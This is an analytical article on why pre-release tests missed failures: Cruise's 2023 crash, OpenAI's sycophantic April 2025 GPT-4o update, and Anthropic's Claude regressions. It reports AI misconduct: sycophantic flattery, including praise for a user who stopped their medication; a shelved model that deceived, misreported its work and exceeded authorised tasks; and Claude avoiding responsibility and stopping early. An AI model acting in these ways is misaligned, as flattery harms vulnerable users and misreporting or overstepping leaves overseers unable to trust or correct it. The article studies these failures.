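In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) identified the defective part as the collision detection subsystem, which could make a car pull over when it should have stayed still. Cruise said the car would have remained stationary on 2 October with the new software. The recall did not cover how the car drove before the impact, such as its acceleration towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

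Showing that an update would have prevented the original incident doesn't show that it will prevent similar ones. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars were illegally passing stopped school buses. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded further violations after the update.

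Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company cut 24% of its staff. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. According to Engadget's *GM ends support for Cruise robotaxis*, GM merged Cruise into its own technical team, which would work first on driver assistance and later on self-driving cars for private owners.

### Why the crash rate gave no warning

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it, citing the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", engineers' term for an unusual situation at the limits of what a system is designed to handle. The cars stayed on the road with the fault for about three more weeks.

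The safety record could say little about this fault. The chance that a car drags someone in a given mile is the product of two probabilities:

chance of hitting a person × chance of driving on afterwards

Cruise's million miles were evidence about the first probability. The second, the chance that a car drives on after hitting a person, can be estimated only from collisions with people, so a car that rarely hits anyone produces little evidence about it. Before 2 October, Cruise's record contained no such collision in which its car had been moving. With no trials, the rule of three gives no upper limit below 100%. The crash that day was one trial and one failure, which rules out only a chance below about 5%.

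Vogt's argument has some merit, because a car that almost never hits anyone will almost never drag anyone, whatever its software does after a collision. The October crash was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles. But a repeat would have had severe consequences, and the company could have reduced the risk by having its cars stay still after hitting someone. Stopped cars might have blocked some traffic, which critics had already complained about.

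### Tests that could have exposed the fault

Engineers can use scenario testing to study rare situations without waiting for them to happen on the road. They put the system in a chosen situation, in simulation or on a closed track, and compare its response with a rule set in advance. For example, a rule could have required a car that may have hit a person to stay still until a remote operator confirmed that it was safe to move. On 2 October, the car asked for remote help, but its software did not make it wait for an answer.

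Cruise staff described the crash as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that a car throwing a pedestrian into another lane is quite foreseeable. That is easier to say in hindsight, but it has happened again. In August 2026, a car in Dallas struck a man and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

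Cruise's engineers could have found the most serious fault without anticipating the Nissan. According to the company's recall report, the fault could occur after the car hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. Someone who had tripped while crossing could have been in the same position.

Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after some collisions with people. An engineer reviewing the design could have asked, before any test, what would happen if the software was wrong about where the person was.

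Reproducing the exact error would have taken many runs. The software placed the woman beside the car because the lidar could detect only her raised leg, and a dummy lying flat might not have caused the same mistake. Testing, for example, six points of impact, four body positions and three speeds, each with a correct and an incorrect map, would have taken 144 simulated collisions, few enough to run them all.

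On 2 October the car was already in the outermost lane, and the map error contributed to its moving. In an inner lane, wrongly detecting a side impact would presumably have made it pull over even with a correct map.

Checking the car's parts separately would probably have missed the problem. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Koopman describes the problem as functional insufficiencies, meaning that a system can work as its designers specified and still be unable to handle a situation safely. The international standard ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard.

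Scenario tests cover only the situations that somebody thinks to include. A simulator that gave the lidar a perfect view of the bumper would not have reproduced the error. The tests also don't show how often a situation occurs on the road, so they complement mileage data but can't replace it.

The investigations also do not show whether Cruise had ever tested what its cars did after hitting someone. Both firms excluded the company's wider safety processes from their work, so neither explained why nobody had caught the fault earlier. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and Cruise redacted much of the published analysis. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS, 2024) noted that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

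Even so, the central findings count against Cruise. Exponent established that the software misclassified the collision, that the map was wrong, and that the car moved off with the woman underneath. Other criticisms rely more on hindsight. Koopman argues that a safety driver in the car might have prevented the first impact and could have been expected to stop the dragging. The claim about the dragging is much more certain, because any driver who felt the impact would have had a reason to keep the car stopped.

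Regulators now also examine what a self-driving car does after a collision. In January 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Blad reports that the investigation will cover both the car's driving before the impact and its response afterward.

The rule to test for a driverless car is at least easy to state, since a car that has hit someone should stay still. Such a rule is harder to write for a chatbot, because the same friendly reply can help one user and harm another.

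## The ChatGPT update withdrawn for flattery in April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Users complained right away that it praised everything. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a more worrying exchange, in which a user reported stopping their medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." OpenAI began withdrawing the version three days after the rollout ended.

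Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, meaning that a chatbot flatters users or agrees with them even when they are wrong. OpenAI had tested the update a good deal before release, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

### Four checks before a release

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's postmortem of 2 May, describes how the company reviewed new versions of ChatGPT's models.

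OpenAI's offline evaluations covered maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The company treated the scores as a proxy for how useful the model would be to users.

Experienced model designers also talked to each new version, in sessions OpenAI calls "vibe checks", to catch problems that automated tests miss. They compared the model's behaviour with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

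OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly tested for harm that a malicious user might do with the model. They also covered answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide. OpenAI measured hallucination and deception as well, but mainly to track progress.

Finally, OpenAI ran a small A/B test, comparing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers shown side by side, and how much people used each version.

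*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), explains how the April version came to be released. Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. One version, known internally as HH, stood out in A/B tests. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day, according to four employees.

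### A reward built from thumbs-up ratings

OpenAI shapes a model's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights determine how the trained model behaves.

The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

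An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan. The main signal scores an honest critique at 0.7 and a flattering reply at 0.5, while the ratings signal scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings signal has 10% of the weight, the critique scores higher overall, 0.68 to 0.54. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.66 to 0.62. Neither signal has changed, so testing either one alone would not reveal the shift. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

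Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, adds that reinforcement learning tends to increase whichever reward is easiest to increase. He also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, as a user does with a thumbs-up.

However, most sycophancy may not come from user ratings. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three families of open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Before any training on people's preferences, the models scored at least 92% as high as they did afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

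These were small models trained on published data, so the result may not carry over to ChatGPT. It also addresses a different question from OpenAI's postmortem, since a model can learn most of its sycophancy early and still become noticeably more sycophantic when a developer changes the rewards. But the result suggests that removing the ratings signal would not have removed the behaviour.

### The decision to launch

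The offline evaluations and A/B tests looked good, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered holding back the update because of what it called "the subjective flags of the expert testers", but decided to launch it.

Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, before the public noticed the problem, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to validate users with over-the-top language, and its members had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion stayed outside the formal review.

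Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the expert testers. That is easier to say in hindsight. Testers may often find something odd about a new model, and a company that stopped every release over a vague doubt would release very little. OpenAI has not published how often such warnings turned out to be unimportant.

The better argument against the launch is that the metrics did not contradict the testers' concerns. The testers disliked the model's manner towards users, which no evaluation measured, so high scores in maths and coding were not evidence that they were wrong. Only the A/B test was at all relevant to their complaint, and it measured whether users liked the model.

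The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

### Why approval can't measure a fault that users like

A user who gives a thumbs-up is grading the model. A grader who likes the model's failures is worse than one who misses some of them, because the model's score then improves as it fails more often.

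If users approved of 80% of honest answers and 90% of flattering ones, a version that flattered in 10% of its answers would get 81% approval, and one that flattered in 30% would get 83%. The second version would win an A/B test, and adding more users would only make the company more certain of the wrong choice.

The assumption that people like flattery has some support. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a paper on relationship advice from chatbots, cites a study by Sharma and colleagues in which human raters often preferred sycophantic answers to truthful corrections. OpenAI also used thumbs-up ratings to help train the model and then to help judge it in the A/B test, so the test was a poor check on how the ratings had affected training.

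Another problem is that people rate an answer seconds after reading it, but the harm from bad encouragement may take weeks to appear. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the incident, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Counting daily return visits can also miss harm, since someone who is becoming dependent on a chatbot also comes back every day.

Small A/B tests also include few of the people most at risk. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test on 10,000 users would include about seven of them, too few to noticeably affect an average.

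Users objected once everyone had the update, despite the good A/B result. The A/B figures averaged over everyone in the test, while the complaints came from what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call the company's most vocal users. The praise was also so extreme that people could share screenshots of it as a joke. Milder flattery might have drawn the same good ratings without the complaints.

### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

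In the postmortem, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or personality issues, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try new versions early in an optional "alpha" phase, give hands-on testing more weight, and announce small updates more fully. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and that no outsider had been able to verify them.

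The first measurable evidence came with GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a training reward. On a fixed set of test messages, sycophancy fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. Early A/B tests, which this time measured sycophancy directly, found sycophantic answers 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. OpenAI did not explain how closely the score used in training resembled the one used in testing. If they were similar, part of the improvement on the fixed set may show only that the model had learned to score well with the grader.

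Outside tests also found an improvement. In one by Kirgis and colleagues, an AI model played the user in 20-turn conversations and a grader rated how strongly the chatbot flattered it. GPT-4o averaged 1.66 in ChatGPT and GPT-5 averaged 0.78. Researchers at Stanford and MIT found GPT-5 safer in conversations about mental health, although the Stanford team said it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

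The commercial pressure behind the April decision continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also lets people choose a "friendly" personality.

OpenAI's later safety reports describe more testing but give fewer figures on flattery. In October 2025 OpenAI published new evaluations after working with more than 170 mental health experts. By November it was testing every release for signs of unhealthy emotional attachment, a narrower problem related to sycophancy. The chat version of GPT-5.1 did slightly worse on that test than the model it replaced, and OpenAI released it anyway while investigating, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025).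 Neither that report nor the ones for ChatGPT's default models of May and August 2026 gives a sycophancy score. OpenAI may still measure sycophancy, but outsiders can't follow the trend from the published reports.

OpenAI's August report, *GPT-5.6* (2026), describes another case in which offline and online tests disagreed. In difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of unacceptable replies rose from 3.3% in the June version to 9.9% in GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant increase. OpenAI saw no such increase in its tests with real users, so it launched the model and promised to keep monitoring. That decision was more defensible than the one in April 2025, because the online test looked for bad replies instead of measuring whether people were pleased. But OpenAI had warned in the GPT-5.1 report that bad replies of this kind are so rare that small A/B tests measure them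 imprecisely, so the online result is weak evidence against the offline one.

OpenAI has since stopped at least one release because of how the model behaved. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks users had authorised. *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (Digital Trends) notes that the model was also better at finishing complex work.

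This is good evidence that OpenAI kept its promise to treat behaviour as a reason to block a launch. But the tests found the problem this time, so it doesn't show what the company would do in a harder situation like that of April 2025, when the tests missed it.

### Flattery in 2026

Sycophancy remains common, but its rate depends heavily on the question. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) measured how often models praised users excessively. On moral reasoning, GPT-5.4 did so in 53.9% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Flash in 67.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 41.9%. Claude's rate was only 1.3% on economics questions and 0.3% on chemistry questions, so a release test made up of factual questions would find almost no excessive praise.

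Anthropic's figures for Claude are lower but equally uneven. In an excerpt that Willison quotes, the company reports sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance overall, but 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships.

The way people reach a model also matters. Most researchers test models through an API, a connection for software developers, while the public uses an app with its own instructions and features. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) compared the two for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. It used 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged each poster to be at fault. Klem and Peters checked whether each chatbot softened its criticism, validated the poster or accepted the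 poster's version of events.

The apps were generally more sycophantic than the APIs. In the largest gap, the odds of a sycophantic answer were 7.56 times as high in the app, which would raise a rate of 30% to 76%. A separate test gave the chatbots both sides of the same quarrel and counted how often they cleared both people of blame. DeepSeek did this more often through its API (82.3% of cases) than in its app (43%). An older version of GPT-4o graded the answers about the Reddit posts, and two people checked a sample of its grades.

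The choice of benchmark can reverse a ranking. Klem and Peters cite two tests of the same models. Gemini rated as the most sycophantic on the first, which mostly measured whether a model gives up a correct answer under pressure, and the least sycophantic on the second, which mostly measured whether a model protects the user's self-image. A company that advertises a "less sycophantic" chatbot needs to specify which of these behaviors it means.

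### Whether a test could have caught it

Lambert thinks OpenAI handled the aftermath very well, and finds it impressive in some ways that such mistakes don't happen more often, given how little information AI companies have when they release a model. OpenAI reversed the update within days and published a frank account of a bad decision. It also argued that it can't predict every problem and that real use will reveal some of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly concedes that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

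That is true of testing in general but a weak excuse here, because OpenAI had already instructed its models in its Model Spec not to be sycophantic, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025). Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022, and OpenAI was working on its own when it launched the update.

In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, asks the harder question of what a sycophancy test would have shown. OpenAI would have had to decide how much flattery was too much. Comparing HH with the version already in use might have understated the problem, because that version, released in late March, was also sycophantic.

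The rollback restored this March version. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, but the company did not want to lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding. So OpenAI reversed the worst of the flattery within days and left a milder form in place. GPT-4o remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

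Speed is also less reassuring when ChatGPT has 500 million weekly users, because a harmful reply that reaches one in 100,000 of them reaches 5,000 people in a week. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom died. Their reporting can't show how many of these crises flattery caused, or which version of the model each person was using.

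A sycophancy test in April 2025 would probably have given the expert testers a measurement to weigh against the A/B results, but it would not have caught faults that nobody had thought to measure. Anthropic had such a test three years earlier, yet it has published postmortems about drops in Claude's quality that its internal tests missed.

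## Two drops in Claude's quality that internal tests missed

Unlike OpenAI, which had no release test for flattery in April 2025, Anthropic did test the quality of Claude's answers. But in August 2025 and again in March 2026, customers complained for weeks that Claude had got worse before Anthropic's tests showed a problem. The customers were right both times, but some tests were too coarse to detect the fault, and others ran on a different setup from the one customers were using.

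### Three faults in August 2025

Users began reporting worse answers in early August 2025. Anthropic could not at first tell these reports from the usual complaints, and opened an investigation only when the reports became more frequent late in the month. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three separate faults in the computer systems that run Claude, with no change to the models.

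The earliest was a routing fault, which began on 5 August. Anthropic was preparing servers that would let its model Sonnet 4 take in up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. Its software mistakenly sent some ordinary requests to these servers, and the answers were worse. At first, this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased the number of misrouted requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

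About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one misrouted message. Even at a misrouting rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 45 requests has about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. The system also tended to send follow-up messages to the same server, so one user could get poor answers for a whole conversation while a colleague noticed nothing.

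On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to words that did not belong, so the answer to an English question could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. The problem lasted up to nine days, depending on the model.

At about the same time, a fault in a compiler, the program that translates engineers' code into instructions for a chip, began to make Claude drop the most probable next word from its options. Anthropic confirmed the problem in the Haiku 3.5 model and suspected it in Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

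Customers who used Claude through Amazon or Google were much less affected. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, and neither had the other two faults. Testing Claude through Google would therefore have given an outsider no reason to believe the complaints.

### How a workaround hid the compiler fault

A language model works out a probability for every possible next word, discards the least likely ones, and picks from the rest. Suppose a sentence begins "The capital of France is" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 97%. If the software drops "Paris", the model has to pick from the words that share the remaining 3%, which are mostly bad answers.

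Anthropic had seen a similar problem in December 2024, when Claude occasionally dropped the most probable word even on the setting that should always choose it. The model computed its probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the chip works natively with more precise 32-bit numbers, and the compiler converted only some of the steps. The resulting rounding differences could make two steps identify different words as the most probable, and the right word was then dropped. Anthropic's engineers added a workaround.

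In August 2025 they rewrote this code to remove the rounding problem and took out the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding another fault. To save time, the chip used an approximate method to find the most probable words, and this method returned completely wrong results for some batch sizes and model configurations.

The fault was very hard to isolate because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 but removed the new code there anyway. The company also replaced the approximate method with an exact one after finding that the exact one was no longer much slower.

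InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes Mike Hearn, a Hacker News commenter, who found the apparent absence of unit tests most interesting. Unit tests check one component against a known answer. The test that Anthropic showed for the compiler fault only printed its results. Hearn objected to the company's plan to rely even more on evaluations of the whole system.

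He has a point. If a test checks directly whether the most probable word is on the list, one miss proves there is a fault. An evaluation that scores finished answers has to detect the same fault despite the ordinary variation in the quality of Claude's answers. Even so, a unit test would have caught the fault only if it covered the batch sizes at which the method failed.

### Why the 2025 tests showed nothing

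Anthropic normally relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups. It gave several reasons why these missed the faults. One is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. For example, if Claude makes a syntax error in a program, it may see the error message and correct it. A test that checks only the finished program will then record a pass, but the user still waits longer and pays for the extra work.

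The faults also overlapped. They produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, which together looked like random variation. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine server change. Privacy rules slowed the investigation because they limit when engineers can read customers' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. Relaxing these rules would make debugging faster but seriously weaken the protection they give people.

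Arithmetic explains much of the rest. A test of 500 prompts would meet a fault affecting 0.8% of requests about four times:

500 × 0.008 = 4

The test would have a 98% chance of hitting the fault at least once. But suppose Claude normally passes 80% of the prompts, and misrouting cuts that to 40% on the requests it affects. Four misrouted prompts would then reduce the number of passes by between one and two out of about 400, while chance alone typically moves it by about nine. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests went to the wrong servers, the same test would have lost about 32 passes, which is hard to miss. Anthropic would have seen that drop only if it had run the test during that hour, through the same servers that its customers were using.

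Anthropic's public notices were also slightly premature. On 9 September, in *Model output quality* (2025), a log on its status page, Anthropic described the routing fault as resolved and said it had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. In the postmortem eight days later, the company gave the 16% figure and said the fix had finished reaching its own platform by 16 September.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

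The next drop came from Claude Code itself. The software around a model, which engineers call a harness, controls the model's instructions, how much of the earlier conversation it receives and how long it reasons before acting. Changing any of these can make the product worse even if the model stays the same.

In January 2026, Claude Code had a harness fault that lasted two days. Two months later the trouble lasted much longer. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces it to three changes:

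| Change | Dates | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found Claude less intelligent |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Cheaper, faster restarts | A bug kept clearing it, and Claude became forgetful |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Shorter output | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

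Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks. At the high setting, some users waited so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the medium setting was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. The company therefore made it the default and told users in a message inside the program. Most people kept the default, and many disliked the results. Anthropic later called this "the wrong tradeoff".

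In this case the tests showed a small loss, which Anthropic accepted. But an average over many tasks can hide a larger loss on the hardest ones, and those tasks may be why people pay for the product.

Anthropic began clearing old reasoning to help people who came back to a session after a break. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made earlier changes. Anthropic also caches a processed copy of a recent conversation so that it doesn't have to process everything again with each message, but the copy expires after a period of inactivity. The whole conversation then has to be processed again anyway, which is slow and expensive, so Anthropic decided to shorten it by dropping old reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour.

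The software should have done this once, but it did it at every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of a task, Claude lost its reasoning for that task as well, and carried on with less and less idea of why it was doing what it was doing. The change was intended to save users' allowance, but it also made each request miss the cache, which Anthropic thinks is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast.

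Anthropic released the instruction to write less alongside Opus 4.7, a new model that tends to be wordy. It limited Claude to 25 words between actions, and to 100 words in final answers unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality. After complaints, Anthropic removed lines from Claude's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

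### Why staff use missed the forgetting bug

Anthropic's staff use Claude Code every day, but many of them were using a version for trying out new features, not the public version. An experiment that ran only inside the company made the forgetting bug harder to reproduce. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displays reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so testers missed it even when they tried the public version. Anthropic says several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole program and automated verification also missed the bug.

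Some customers routinely return to idle sessions, which Anthropic called a corner case. Willison (2026) estimated that he spends more time in sessions he has left and come back to than in new ones. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a Hacker News discussion of the postmortem, another user described planning a task with Claude, leaving it to run, and often returning more than an hour later. An automated test would rarely reproduce this unless someone had written it to wait an hour or simulate the wait.

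Anthropic later ran its AI code reviewer on the changes that had introduced the bug. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found it and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but it is only one bug, which the engineers already knew about. Judging the reviewer also requires knowing how many false alarms it raises on harmless changes.

Developers who used Claude through the API had none of these problems. A benchmark run through the API would have shown Claude working normally throughout March and April, while people using the same model in Claude Code were getting worse results. Klem and Peters found a similar gap for flattery. A published benchmark score is evidence about the version tested, so a buyer of a different version needs separate evidence.

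### How many tasks it takes to detect a 3% drop

The instruction to write less is the clearest case in which the tests could have been too small. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Anthropic did not say how many tasks its evaluations contained, or whether 3% meant percentage points. Suppose the old version passes 80% of tasks, the new version passes 77%, and a developer runs n different tasks on each.

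The measured gap between the two will vary by chance. Its standard error, the typical size of that variation, is

√((0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) ÷ n) = √(0.337 ÷ n)

By the usual 5% standard, a gap counts as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were exactly that large, the measured one would fall short half the time. For an 80% chance of success, the true gap has to be larger by another 0.84 standard errors, which makes 2.8 in total:

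0.03 = 2.8 × √(0.337 ÷ n)

n = 0.337 × (2.8 ÷ 0.03)² ≈ 2,900

The developer needs about 2,900 tasks for each version to reliably detect a 3-point drop. With 500 for each, a real drop of that size would produce a significant result only about one time in five. A test that small would probably show "no regressions" whether or not the new version was worse. Detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many tasks.

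The developer can use fewer tasks by running both versions on the same ones and looking only at those where the results differ. This removes the variation due to some tasks being harder than others. If the two versions give different results on 10% of tasks, about 870 tasks are enough.

A developer that runs many evaluations should also be careful about reacting to the worst result. At the 5% standard, twenty evaluations of a harmless change will produce one false alarm on average. Anthropic found its 3% drop in one evaluation out of a broader set, so some of it could be chance, though seeing it in two models makes that less likely. Removing the instruction was still sensible, since the only downside was slightly longer responses.

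People outside Anthropic have tried to watch for such drops. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* describes a project, started because of the 2025 postmortem, that runs the latest public version of Claude Code every day on a set of programming tasks. Its great advantage is that it tests what customers use. But it ran only 50 tasks a day, and at a pass rate of 80%, chance alone would give the daily score a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Its maker conceded on Hacker News that the daily ranges were too wide to be very useful, and said weekly totals were more sensitive.

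A co-author of the benchmark SWE-bench suggested running 300 tasks five or ten times a day, in the same discussion where Thariq, of the Claude Code team, confirmed the January 2026 fault. That would be 1,500 to 3,000 runs, close to the figure above, although repeating a task adds less information than running a new one. The tracker's maker put the cost of 50 tasks at $100 to $150 in API fees. At that price, running 2,900 tasks on each of two versions would cost between $12,000 and $17,000. That is a lot for a volunteer project but very little for Anthropic, though it would add up if the company repeated the test for every line of its instructions.

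### The outside audit

The best-known outside evidence came from a customer's session logs. Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, complained on GitHub that Claude Code had become less effective since about February. She based this on an audit of 6,852 session logs containing almost 235,000 tool calls (actions such as opening or editing a file). TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* quotes her as writing that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences. The full text of the complaint is *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* by benvanik (2026), who had Claude write it from logs of his work between 30 January and 1 April.

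The audit found that Claude had started to change code without first reading it:

| Measure | 30 Jan to 12 Feb | 13 Feb to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These measures are useful because they record how an agent works as well as whether it finishes. A benchmark that checks only finished programs could miss such a change for a long time.

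Anthropic's postmortem confirms the general complaint, but it explains less of the audit than it seems to. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* says the symptoms "align closely" with Anthropic's three causes, though it notes that the postmortem does not verify every claim. But most of the fall in files read came before 4 March, when Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort. The forgetting bug overlapped with only the last week of the logs, and the instruction to write less came two weeks after the logs ended.

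Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny on Hacker News) offered another explanation for the February decline. On 9 February, Claude Code had begun letting the new Opus 4.6 set the length of its own thinking. The postmortem does not list this as a fault. The audit's author replied that he had switched this feature off and set the effort to maximum. If he had done so throughout, neither the feature nor the lower default would have affected his sessions, and the cause of most of the decline he reported remains unknown.

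Part of the explanation may be that he was working differently, and different work may need less reading. In February he ran one to three sessions at once on two parts of a project. In early March he moved to between five and ten or more, across ten projects. The audit's percentages imply about 1,200 edits in its good period and about 15,000 in its bad one.

The audit mainly claimed that the decline matched Anthropic's gradual hiding of Claude's reasoning from users. Cherny answered that hiding the reasoning changed only what users see, not how much Claude thinks. The audit also counted 173 occasions after 8 March when Claude tried to stop early or avoid responsibility, and none before. But the count came from a script written in response to this behaviour, so the earlier zero may mean only that the script was not yet running.

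One suggestion in the audit is worth considering whatever caused the decline. Anthropic could track, across all its customers, signals such as how often users have to tell Claude to keep going. A sudden change would give an early warning, and engineers might not have to read anyone's conversation to see it.

### The company's explanations

Many customers were angrier about Anthropic's response than about the faults. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. It then said it had made some of the changes for users' benefit, and published the full account weeks later.

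Customers also suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had quietly made Claude cheaper to run. The company told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but that the problems in Claude Code had specific technical causes. If they had worked as designed, all three changes would have reduced the computing Claude Code needed. This makes the suspicion reasonable but doesn't prove it, because the changes would also have shortened waits and made users' allowances last longer.

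Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. That may be true of the models, but Anthropic knowingly gave up some quality in Claude Code when it lowered the default effort. Customers who read the statement as a promise about the product would have misunderstood it.

### What Anthropic promised in 2025 and what failed in 2026

In September 2025, Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, continuous quality tests on the systems its customers use, and faster tools for investigating users' reports. In the Hacker News discussion of the 2026 postmortem, a subscriber asked why the continuous tests had not caught the new faults. The postmortem does not mention the earlier promises.

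The new tests may have missed the 2026 faults because they checked the wrong layer. The 2025 faults were in the servers, and tests sent through the API would find that kind of fault. In 2026 the API was fine and the faults were in Claude Code. Anthropic has not said whether its continuous tests included Claude Code or any sessions that had been idle.

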